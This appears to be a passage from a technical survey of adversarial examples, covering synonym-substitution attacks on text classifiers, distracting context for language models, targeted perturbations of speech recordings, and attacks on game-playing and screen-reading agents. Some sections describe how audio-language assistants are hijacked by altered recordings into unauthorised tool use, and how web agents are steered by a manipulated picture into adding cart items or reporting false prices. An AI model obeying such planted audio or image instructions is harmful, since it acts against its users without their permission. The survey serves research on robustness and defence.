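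### Whether replacing words keeps the meaning

Other researchers stayed closer to the image attacks and replaced words with synonyms. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two of these attacks, one that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018 and TextFooler, from 2019. Both swap words until a classifier changes its label, for instance from "positive" to "negative" for a film review. TextFooler ranks the words by importance and makes the best available swap at each point. The 2018 attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps many altered texts and combines the most successful ones.

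Many of the swaps are poor synonyms. TextFooler changed a review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier then labeled the review negative, a reasonable label for the new wording. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the 2018 attack's averaged 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the 2018 attack's had more errors than the originals.

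They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It swapped a word only if the two words and the two whole texts were very similar by automatic measures and the grammar checker found no new error. The average ratings for meaning rose to about 4. The attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on a set of short film reviews, and from at least 85% to under 15% on four other sets of texts. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, success on the film reviews rose to 52.9%.

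Some valid attacks remained. In one review, changing "film" to "films" changed the label from negative to positive. The strict limits may also have excluded some good synonyms, so the lower success rates could understate the weakness. Text models are therefore oversensitive to harmless rewording, but far less so than the early success rates suggested.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four widely used synonym substitution attacks produce many replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One reason is that a word can have several senses, and a synonym for one sense may not fit the sentence. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people wrote the substitutions. They found a substantial number that kept the meaning and fooled the classifier, but their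 texts read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms.

Even a perfect synonym can change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" in text for a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Another objection is that artificial changes may not resemble real edits. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) therefore replaced SQuAD paragraphs with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, and these ordinary edits also lowered reading systems' scores.

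### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

The systems of 2017 did a single task, but people now use large language models for many tasks, with long prompts that often contain irrelevant material. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding one irrelevant sentence to a school mathematics problem. In one problem, Maria buys soap that lasts two months, and the added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. They started from 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, checked that the additions did not change the correct answers, and tested 4,000 altered versions.

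OpenAI's Codex model solved 95% of the original problems when the prompt included an example worked out step by step, but 72.4% with the extra sentence. Each problem had about 40 versions, and the model solved all of them for only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was unrelated. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

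Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, stayed accurate on this test. The researchers then designed much simpler questions with more distracting text. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, insert up to five statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are, with the answer always being two.

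Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. It did not fall this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, so R1's long answers may be a result of confusion as much as a cause of it.

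Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that distractors affect both a model's choice of steps and its arithmetic. Reasoning still seems to help overall. In *DAGGER* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in Bangla, distractors lowered standard models' scores by up to 40.7 percentage points and reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points, though the reasoning models used about five times as much text to reach their answers.

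### Searching for sentences that cause errors

The distractors in these mathematics tests came from templates or general designs, not from a search for ones that fooled a particular model. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) ran such a search in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. Their method, CatAttack, uses one language model to propose additions to a problem and another to check whether the target model's answer is wrong. Because reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, they searched for attacks on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried those attacks on DeepSeek R1.

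V3 correctly solved 1,618 of 2,000 problems, and the search found a successful attack on 574 of those. Of these attacks, 114 also led R1 to a wrong answer. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand, and only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning. A program that searches for a model's errors will also find changes to the problem that make the old answer wrong, as happened with the synonym attacks.

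From the valid attacks, the researchers took three sentences that fit any problem: advice to save 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They tested these sentences on 225 new problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without the added sentences, and at least one of the three caused an error in 4.5% of cases.

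The threefold increase is weaker evidence than it looks. If 1.5% is the chance of error in a single attempt, three independent attempts with no added sentence would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. The results for single sentences avoid this problem. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The cat fact left it unchanged, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of error. The suggested answer is also not really irrelevant, since a person might take it as a hint. The additions had a clearer effect on length, more than doubling R1's response in 16% of cases, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use.

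### Documents that resemble the question

The closest successor to AddSent for language models adds whole paragraphs. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used questions that require several facts and added fake paragraphs that lead through similar steps to a wrong answer. Four such paragraphs reduced GPT-4's F1 score from 91.1 to 77.0.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared this kind of distractor with random text. They gave models 2,766 examples, drawn from eleven existing tests of reading, reasoning, social bias and tool use, in each of four conditions. The prompt contained no distractor, a random document, a random chat history, or a text that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

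| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Text resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |

These scores are harmonic means, so a few low results reduce them sharply. The effect also varied widely between tests. Adding texts that resembled the question lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on a test that requires combining several documents. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in the table, so the drops may be smaller today.

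The random documents show how much accuracy a model loses to ordinary irrelevant text, but they are not adversarial examples. The texts resembling the question are closer to AddSent, because they were designed to distract but not tailored to a particular model.

Other studies from 2026 found that distractors remain a problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reported that its model's scores on factual questions fell by 30–40% when documents without the answer were added. Training with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that leading models performed well when other records had names similar to the right one, but became less accurate when other records had the same format and offered plausible alternative answers.

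*When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) tested models on facts such as the year a company was founded, and counted how many correct answers became wrong after the researchers added irrelevant text. On the questions where each model was initially least accurate, 50% of GPT-5's correct answers became wrong, as did 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Some of those answers might have changed anyway, because a model that is unsure of a fact can answer differently between attempts.

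Distracting text can also be an instruction. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests models on texts that they should only translate or edit but that contain harmless remarks about format or style. Attackers can plant such instructions to redirect an agent.

Irrelevant text that contains no instructions can also mislead agents. Lee and colleagues gave their models tools such as document search and a calculator, and let them work in several steps. The tools improved results on clean prompts, but when the prompts contained distractors, the models did worse with tools than without them. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to mistaken guesses that the agent carries into later steps, and partly to repeated searches that bring in more irrelevant text.

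## Speech recordings altered to be transcribed as a chosen phrase

A digital speech recording is a list of numbers called samples, often 16,000 for each second, that trace the sound wave. An attacker can adjust every sample slightly, as with the pixels of an image, whereas the words in a text cannot change by tiny amounts. The main difference from images is that the model outputs a whole sentence instead of a single label.

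An untargeted attack on speech is often of little use. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, remark that making a system write "sentense" for "sentence" hardly helps an attacker. They set a stricter goal. Given a recording $x$ and a phrase $t$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that $x+\delta$ sounds like $x$ but the recogniser $C$ transcribes it as the chosen phrase:

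$$C(x+\delta) = t.$$

The output has to match exactly, so a single wrong letter counts as a failure.

### From sound to letters

The attack targeted Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which divides a recording into 50 frames per second and summarises the frequencies in each. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one frame to the next, then gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a special blank symbol, 28 symbols in all.

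The system turns a row of symbols into text by merging identical adjacent symbols and then deleting the blanks. With the blank written as an underscore, "a a b _ _ b" first becomes "a b _ b" and then "abb". The blanks keep the two b's from merging, which allows the system to produce double letters.

A row that reduces to a phrase is called an alignment of that phrase. People stretch and shorten sounds, so a phrase has many alignments, and the training data do not show which frame belongs to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets around this by adding up the probabilities of all of them:

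$$\Pr(p \mid y) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p,y)} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}.$$

Here $\Pi(p,y)$ is the set of alignments of phrase $p$ with one symbol per frame of the recording, and $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability the network assigns to symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum.

Suppose a recording has only two frames, and in each one the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. The most probable row is two blanks, at 0.36, which reduces to nothing. Three rows ("a a", "a _" and "_ a") reduce to "a", and their probabilities add up to 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64, so the best transcription is "a". Greedy decoding takes the single most probable row and outputs nothing. Beam-search decoding follows several rows at once and picks the most probable phrase among them, so it can find the "a". Both methods are approximations, because one second of audio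 has $28^{50}$ possible rows (about $10^{72}$), too many to check them all.

Making a speech recognizer output a chosen phrase is harder than making an image classifier output a chosen label. An attacker can get "ostrich" from an image classifier by raising one score, but a speech recognition network has no single score for a phrase. The phrase's probability is spread over a huge number of alignments between its characters and the audio, and the attacker does not know which alignment is easiest to produce. The network's output must also be decoded into text.

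### Earlier attacks on speech

Some earlier attackers avoided the problem of altering existing recordings by making new sounds. Hidden voice commands, from 2016, are synthetic sounds that a recogniser transcribes as a command. DolphinAttack, from 2017, carries commands on ultrasound that people cannot hear. Both worked through a loudspeaker, but against older recognisers that did not use neural networks. Houdini, also from 2017, altered existing recordings, but could only get them transcribed as phrases that sounded similar to the original. The Houdini paper concluded that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" for speech than for images.

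### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner took the loss that engineers use to train the recogniser and minimised it by changing the recording:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(f(x+\delta),\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad dB_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

The limit $\tau$ is in decibels. It compares the largest sample of the change with the largest sample of the recording:

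$$dB_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}.$$

This decibel measure is the $\ell_\infty$ norm on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB, the largest change to any sample is a tenth of the recording's peak amplitude, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth.

The search starts with a high loudness limit $\tau$ and lowers it each time it finds a change that works, continuing from that change until it can find no further solution. The formula uses the squared $\ell_2$ size and treats loudness as a limit because minimising the largest sample directly tends to make the search swing back and forth around a solution. The gradient runs back from the loss through the network and the frequency conversion to every sample, so the search adjusts the whole recording at once. Earlier work on hidden voice commands built them one frame at a time. The search takes up to 5,000 steps, and a single step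 of the fast gradient sign method was not enough to produce a chosen phrase.

The CTC loss wastes some of this effort. If the target is "ABCD" and the system already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter has to change, but the loss also falls when the A becomes more like an A. In one example, the system produced the target phrase once the loss was below 10, which corresponds to a probability of only about 0.00005. Carlini and Wagner therefore adapted the loss from their image attack, which stops at zero once the target catches up. For a single frame with symbol probabilities $y$ and target symbol $t$, the loss that matches their description is

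$$\ell(y,t) = \max\left(\max_{t'\neq t} y_{t'} - y_t,\; 0\right).$$

The paper has the two terms in the opposite order. That version is zero while the target symbol scores below the highest-scoring alternative and grows once it scores above it, so minimising it would lower the target symbol's score. The paper's formula for silencing speech has the same reversal.

This loss needs a target symbol for every frame, so the attack has two stages. The first uses the CTC loss to find any change that makes the recording transcribe as the chosen phrase, and records the resulting alignment. The second keeps that alignment fixed and reduces the distortion, with a separate constant $c_i$ for each frame because some letters are harder to produce than others.

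### What the attack achieved

"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested attacks on the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech, with ten wrong phrases picked at random as targets for each recording. Every attack that used the CTC loss caused the recording to be transcribed as the target phrase.

| Task | Mean distortion | Peak of the change, relative to the recording's peak |
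|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech to a chosen phrase, refined loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Classical music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The refined loss made the changes less than half as large, but the resulting recordings are guaranteed to work only against greedy decoding. With beam search, the output often came closer to the target phrase without matching it. The distortions also varied widely around the averages. With the CTC loss, 95% of them fell between −15 and −45 dB, or about 18% to 0.6% of the recording's peak.

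A recording can be transcribed as at most fifty characters per second, since each frame can supply at most one character. Silence was the easiest target. This may partly explain why longer recordings were easier to attack, since the attacker can silence unwanted sounds and keep those that fit the target. A short recording may lack the necessary sounds, in which case the attacker has to create them.

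Making one example took about an hour on a single graphics processor, although making ten at once reduced the time for each to a few minutes. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019) found in *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* that more than half of the time was spent correcting the last three characters. They cut the time for one example to four or five minutes by giving more weight to the parts of the recording that correspond to those characters.

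### Whether a quiet change is an inaudible one

Carlini and Wagner called their perturbations nearly inaudible, and compared 31 dB with the difference in loudness between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. But people can hear background noise when the talking stops, and the decibel limit allows as much noise in a pause as in a loud word, because it depends only on the recording's loudest sample.

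Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, replaced the loudness limit with a model of hearing. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. For each short stretch of a recording, they calculated a threshold $\theta_x(k)$ at every frequency $k$, below which a listener should not notice an added sound. Their loss has two parts:

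$$\ell = \ell_{net}(f(x+\delta),\,t) + \alpha \cdot \text{average over } k \text{ of } \max\left(\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\right).$$

The first part measures how far the recogniser's output is from the target. The second adds to the loss only where $\bar p_\delta(k)$, the strength of the change at frequency $k$, is above the threshold. The attack first finds a small change that works, then moves it under the threshold with no further limit on the largest sample. The program raises $\alpha$ while the attack keeps working and lowers it when the attack fails.

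The attacks targeted Lingvo, a speech recogniser that was among the best of its time. In all 1,000 attacks, Lingvo transcribed the altered recording as the attackers' chosen sentence. It transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online to listen through headphones and excluded three who failed simple check questions. The listeners heard unaltered recordings, recordings made with the 2018 attack and recordings made with the masking attack.

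| Question | Unaltered | 2018 attack | Masking attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Is it identical to the original? (yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Which of the two sounds more natural? (chose the original) | – | 82% | 66% |

The 2018 attack was therefore quiet but usually audible. The masking attack was hard to notice in a single recording, where the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. But listeners who could compare the altered recording with the original did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

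Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, asked people to transcribe recordings altered with the 2018 attack. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. It rose from 7% to 10% for people and from 13% to 49% for DeepSpeech. Seven people each transcribed one of seven kinds of audio, so each human figure seems to come from a single person. Still, the result suggests that the words stay clear to a listener who notices the noise, as the definition of an adversarial example requires.

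### Whether the attack survives a loudspeaker and a room

The first two attacks on DeepSpeech and Lingvo fed the altered file directly to the recogniser. If the sound is played aloud instead, the loudspeaker, the echoes in the room and the microphone all change it. The 2018 examples failed when played this way. Random noise too weak to affect the transcription of ordinary recordings could also make them fail. Carlini and Wagner made versions that still worked with such noise added, but the change to the recording had to be about 10 dB louder, roughly three times the amplitude. To work after MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder.

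Qin and colleagues simulated the echoes of 1,000 random rooms and searched for changes to the recordings that worked on average across them. They then tested 100 recordings in 100 new simulated rooms. The 2018 attack and the masking attack without room training succeeded in 0% of cases. Attacks trained on the simulated rooms succeeded in 63% to 65% of cases, or about 50% when they also used masking. Listeners heard noise in 83% of the recordings altered by the attack that combined both methods, compared with 6% of the unaltered recordings in the same study. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples did not fully work when played aloud in a real room.

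Two other attacks from 2018 did work through a loudspeaker. CommanderSong hid commands in music but changed the music considerably. An attack by Yakura and Sakuma worked well only for phrases of two or three words, and in one case the added sound was louder than the original.

The trade-off between working when played aloud and going unnoticed remained in 2026. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) attacked wav2vec 2.0, a widely used open recogniser. He optimised the sound over more than 700 simulated rooms, then played it through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. In the best case, 4 of 10 playbacks were transcribed exactly as the chosen phrase, and listeners still heard the change as noise. Versions made without simulated rooms never succeeded.

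Protopopov expected masking to weaken the attack, because it makes the change quieter, but the success rate rose from 0% to 40%. However, the program increased the masking step by step, so the masked version had 11.5 hours of optimisation and the unmasked version had one hour. The extra time may account for some of the improvement.

### Whisper and other current recognisers

OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022, on roughly 680,000 hours of speech. Whisper generates the transcript one token at a time, with each token depending on the earlier ones, instead of using CTC as DeepSpeech did. It copes well with ordinary noise, which raised the hope that it would resist adversarial noise too.

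Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that Whisper's robustness to random noise does not extend to adversarial changes. With random noise as strong as the speech itself, the largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 33%. An untargeted attack produced a rate of 45% with a change that had about 3,000 times less energy than the speech. A targeted attack on 17 recordings made the models output "OK Google, browse to evil.com" in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Whisper resisted targeted attacks somewhat better than an older recogniser of similar design, which was fooled every time. The attackers knew the models' weights and altered the audio files directly.

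They also attacked the language detection step in multilingual versions of Whisper. When a very small change made the medium-sized model mistake Armenian or Lithuanian for another language, the word error rate exceeded 100%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. A single perturbation computed in advance raised error rates by 20 to 40 percentage points in all the languages tested.

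Other attacks are designed to make Whisper transcribe nothing. Its decoder stops when it produces an end marker, and researchers found in 2024 that the same short sound, placed before any speech, can trigger this marker too early. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports that a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, could be an effective defence.

The filter does not protect against every attack. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, compared it with seven other defences on a small Whisper model. Against the muting sound, the filter reduced the word error rate from 99.5% to 7.5%. Liao and colleagues then tested their own attack, which changes a network's internal description of the speech and generates a new recording from it, rather than adding noise to the original. With the filter in place, the error rate was still 68%. Training on attacks did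 not help much either, with error rates between 67% and 71%.

Ten volunteers judged 86% of these recordings indistinguishable from the originals and transcribed them with a word error rate of 5.5%. The attack also worked when smartphones recorded 100 altered sentences played through a loudspeaker. The speech recognizer's error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered sentences. This is much better than Protopopov's result, but any wrong words counted as a success. The test also covered only three speakers, with the phone facing the loudspeaker indoors.

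These attackers, except those who use a ready-made sound, need the recording before they can compute the change, so they cannot attack live speech. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) removed this obstacle for untargeted attacks. Its system listens to the first few seconds, uses a language model to predict the next words, and produces three seconds of interfering sound in about 0.6 seconds. In its strongest configuration, it raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 from 2% to 36%, about three times the error rate under the best earlier real-time attack. The added sound had a hundredth of the speech's energy, a far larger share than in the attacks on Whisper that used recorded files.

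### Speech language models

Many voice assistants now pass sound directly to a language model, which can answer questions and use tools. An attacker no longer needs to produce a particular transcript and can instead target what the assistant does. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks an assistant about a recording, such as a meeting or a piece of music, that an attacker has altered. The attacker does not know what the user will ask, so the same alteration has to work with many different requests, which attacks on DeepSpeech did not require.

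The attack was tested on 13 models with requests that had not been used to make it. Averaged over the models, the success rate was between 79% and 96% for each of six kinds of misbehaviour, which ranged from refusing a harmless request to using a tool without permission. The method needs a model's weights, but some recordings made with open models also worked on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. In those trials, the recordings caused unauthorised tool use 41% to 65% of the time.

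The evidence that people would not notice the changes is weaker. Chen and colleagues shaped the change to resemble the echo of a room, but they tested sound quality only with automatic measures, not with listeners. The measures compared the altered recording with a copy of the original that already had an echo, so the echo itself did not count as distortion. Their best detector, which used how much weight the model gave to the recording compared with the user's request, caught 93% of attacks, and 69% after they adjusted the attack to avoid it.

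In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) needed access only to the encoder, which converts sound into numbers for the language model. They found a single perturbation that steered Qwen2-Audio's answers across different recordings and speakers.

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, a recent successor to the work on hidden voice commands, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played extra commands while a user was talking to an assistant. Some were ultrasonic, some resembled background noise, and others were audible but in a dialect or language that the user might not follow. The attacks needed no access to the model's weights. They tested 11 agents, and the attacks succeeded 69% of the time on average against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the tests ran in a simulated environment that recorded which tools the agent tried to use, and they caution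 that a real product might not carry out the same actions. They also built a defence that separates overlapping voices and checks whether the commands come from the same speaker. It detected up to 96% of attacks, but gave more false alarms when several people were talking.

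## Changing what an agent sees

FGSM needs a correct label, which an agent's observations lack. Huang and colleagues therefore used the action that the agent itself ranks highest.

### A label for an agent that has none

Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a$ when it observes $x$. The substitute label and the loss are then

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x), \qquad J = -\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x).$$

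One FGSM step alters the agent's observation to make its highest-ranked action less likely. The attack treats that action as the correct label, just as image researchers had used a model's predicted label when they did not know the true label.

The agent's own choice is a doubtful label if the agent plays badly, but Huang and colleagues avoided most such cases by attacking only their best policies. It is also a poor label when several actions are equally good. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, point out that Pong's six actions have only three effects (up, down and nothing). Switching the agent from one "up" action to the other doesn't affect the game, so counting changed actions would overstate the harm. The method may also understate what an attacker could do, because it pushes the agent away from its preferred action without aiming at the worst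 one.

Kos and Song checked whether these duplicates explain why the agent's choice changes so easily. They took one Pong frame, altered it by varying amounts in the FGSM direction and in a random direction, and mapped the action the agent chose at each point. The map was broken into small regions, and it stayed fragmented after they merged the duplicate actions.

DQN needs a further adjustment. A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its policy gives that action a probability of 1. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes which action comes first, so the loss stays at zero and its gradient is zero too. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities with a function called softmax:

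$$p(a\mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}}.$$

Suppose the Q-values for "down", "stay" and "up" are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The softmax probabilities are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, and the loss is 0.77. If a small change to the image lowers the first Q-value to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.83, although the agent still moves down. The attacker can therefore use the gradient of the loss to decide how to change the image. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the attack, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

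### Attacks on four Atari games

The four games were Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and each of the three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C), Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights. Of each five, they kept up to three that scored at least 80% of the maximum late in training. Each result is the average return over ten episodes. In the white-box tests, the attacker altered every observation.

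"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" compared three versions of FGSM, one for each common norm. If an observation has $d$ numbers, the budgets are $\epsilon$ in $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ in $\ell_2$ and $\epsilon d$ in $\ell_1$. An Atari observation has 28,224 numbers, so at $\epsilon = 0.001$ the budgets are 0.001, 0.168 and 28.224, respectively.

| Norm | How the attack spends its budget | Budget |
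|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | Moves every number by the same amount | 0.001 each |
| $\ell_2$ | Moves each number in proportion to its gradient | Length of 0.168 |
| $\ell_1$ | Moves the numbers with the largest gradients as far as they will go | Total of 28.2, enough to turn 28 black pixels white |

In many cases, the $\ell_\infty$ attack at $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the agent's return by at least half. Agents trained with each of the three algorithms were vulnerable, but DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to $\ell_\infty$ changes in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking is based on few policies; for Seaquest with A3C, only one was good enough to include.

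At the same $\epsilon$, the $\ell_1$ attack did the most damage, partly because of how Huang and colleagues set the budgets. Every change that fits the $\ell_\infty$ budget also fits the $\ell_1$ budget, so the $\ell_1$ attacker has more options.

In one Pong frame, the $\ell_1$ attack drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. This is a borderline adversarial example because the attack changed what the picture shows, though it changed few pixels. A person who saw only that frame could not tell which ball was real, but might work it out from the ball's earlier path. The uniform $\ell_\infty$ attack did not change what the picture shows.

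Huang and colleagues also attacked agents whose weights the attacker did not know, using perturbations made for other agents. These attacks were less effective but still lowered the return in most games.

### Changes smaller than one brightness step

An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step. If the original pixels fall exactly on these steps, saving the altered frame as an 8-bit image rounds every pixel back to its original value and removes the attack. Huang and colleagues note that the altered and original inputs are indistinguishable in 8-bit form.

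The attack works in their experiments because the software converts brightness to decimal fractions before passing it to the network, and the attacker changes those fractions. *Feature Squeezing*, a 2017 paper on detecting adversarial examples, points out more generally that neural networks treat their input as continuous, although digital images are not. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that it is not rational for a classifier to respond to differences smaller than the precision of its input.

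The result at 0.001 is therefore strong evidence that the policy is oversensitive, but not that someone could defeat an agent through its camera or screen with a change that small. The attacker would have to alter the numbers after the image software has processed them. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a virus in that software could do this, or that someone could tamper with images sent wirelessly from a robot to a computer. The virus is the more likely route, because a wireless link would usually carry brightness in whole steps, which are too coarse for a change of 0.001. An attacker with that much control over the software might find it simpler to change the agent's actions directly.

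Slightly larger changes survive rounding. Kos and Song also attacked a Pong agent with $\epsilon = 0.005$, which rounds to one full step. For image classifiers, *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that accuracy already declines at a budget of 1/255. The $\ell_1$ attack survives too, because it changes a few pixels by large amounts. Rounding therefore undermines the most striking figure in the Atari study but not its general finding.

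A real camera makes an attack harder still, because an attacker outside the computer can change only the scene in front of it. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a self-driving car, but did not test this. Xiao and colleagues list ten ways of attacking an agent's observations and class none of them as physically feasible. They consider changing the environment itself, such as the surface of a road, more practical. They also object that Huang and colleagues' white-box attacker needs the exact trained model and has no clear malicious goal.

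### Comparison with random noise

An agent's return may fall under an adversarial perturbation simply because the agent copes badly with any disturbance. To test this, Kos and Song trained an agent with A3C to play Pong from frames of 42 by 42 pixels, then added either FGSM perturbations or random noise to every frame. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect and noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced the agent's score, while FGSM was already effective at 0.001.

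The comparison also holds for changes large enough to survive rounding. Noise of 0.02, or about five brightness steps, did less harm than an FGSM change of about one step. The direction of a change therefore matters more than its size, as it does with images.

The noise was an imperfect control. Kos and Song drew it from between 0 and its maximum, so it could only brighten the picture. The effects of random noise tend to cancel out only if the noise averages zero, so some of the damage at 0.05 may come from the brightening. A better control would randomly add or subtract exactly $\epsilon$ to each pixel, which would match the FGSM perturbation in every norm. The test also covered only one game and one training algorithm.

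### Who was first

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir) appeared in January 2017, a month before Huang and colleagues published their work. It describes an attack on a DQN agent that was still learning Pong. The attacker trained a second agent to lose, then altered the frames the victim learned from so that the losing agent's moves would look best to the victim. The attacker did not know the victim's weights, so it computed the changes on a copy trained alongside the victim. The victim's results soon fell below those of an agent trained without interference, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

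This attack is closer to poisoning than to an ordinary adversarial example, because it changes what the agent learns. Huang and colleagues cite it that way, and describe their work as the first to use adversarial examples to interfere with a trained agent.

However, Behzadan and Munir also ran a test that was much more like an attack on an image classifier. They saved copies of the victim's network at intervals during normal training, and altered 100 observations from its memory to make it prefer a randomly chosen action. One of their two methods succeeded every time, so they were the first to show that single observations can fool a Q-network. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they did not feed the altered observations to a fully trained agent and measure its score. Some of the saved copies also came from early in training, when the agent's preferred action was not necessarily a good one, so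 changing it did not always cause an error.

Kos and Song describe the work of Huang and colleagues as concurrent and independent, since both groups submitted to the same workshop. Which group attacked an agent first therefore depends on whether an attack only has to change the agent's action or has to make it lose the game.

### Agents that read screens

Many newer agents are built on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. A web agent built this way receives a screenshot and a user's request and outputs its next move as text, which a parser turns into a click or a keystroke. The missing label is no longer a problem, because the attacker can choose the text the model should produce and lower the loss for it, as in a targeted attack on a classifier. But the attacker usually controls only one image on the page and does not know what the user will ask. The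 model's output also has to be in a form the parser accepts.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) considered an attacker who sells a product or writes a post on a website. The attacker could change each pixel of one picture by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels, and the picture took up less than 5% of the page. Across the 200 tasks, the attacker's goals included making the agent add an item to the shopping cart or report a false price. The researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete without an attack, and started the agent on the page with the altered picture.

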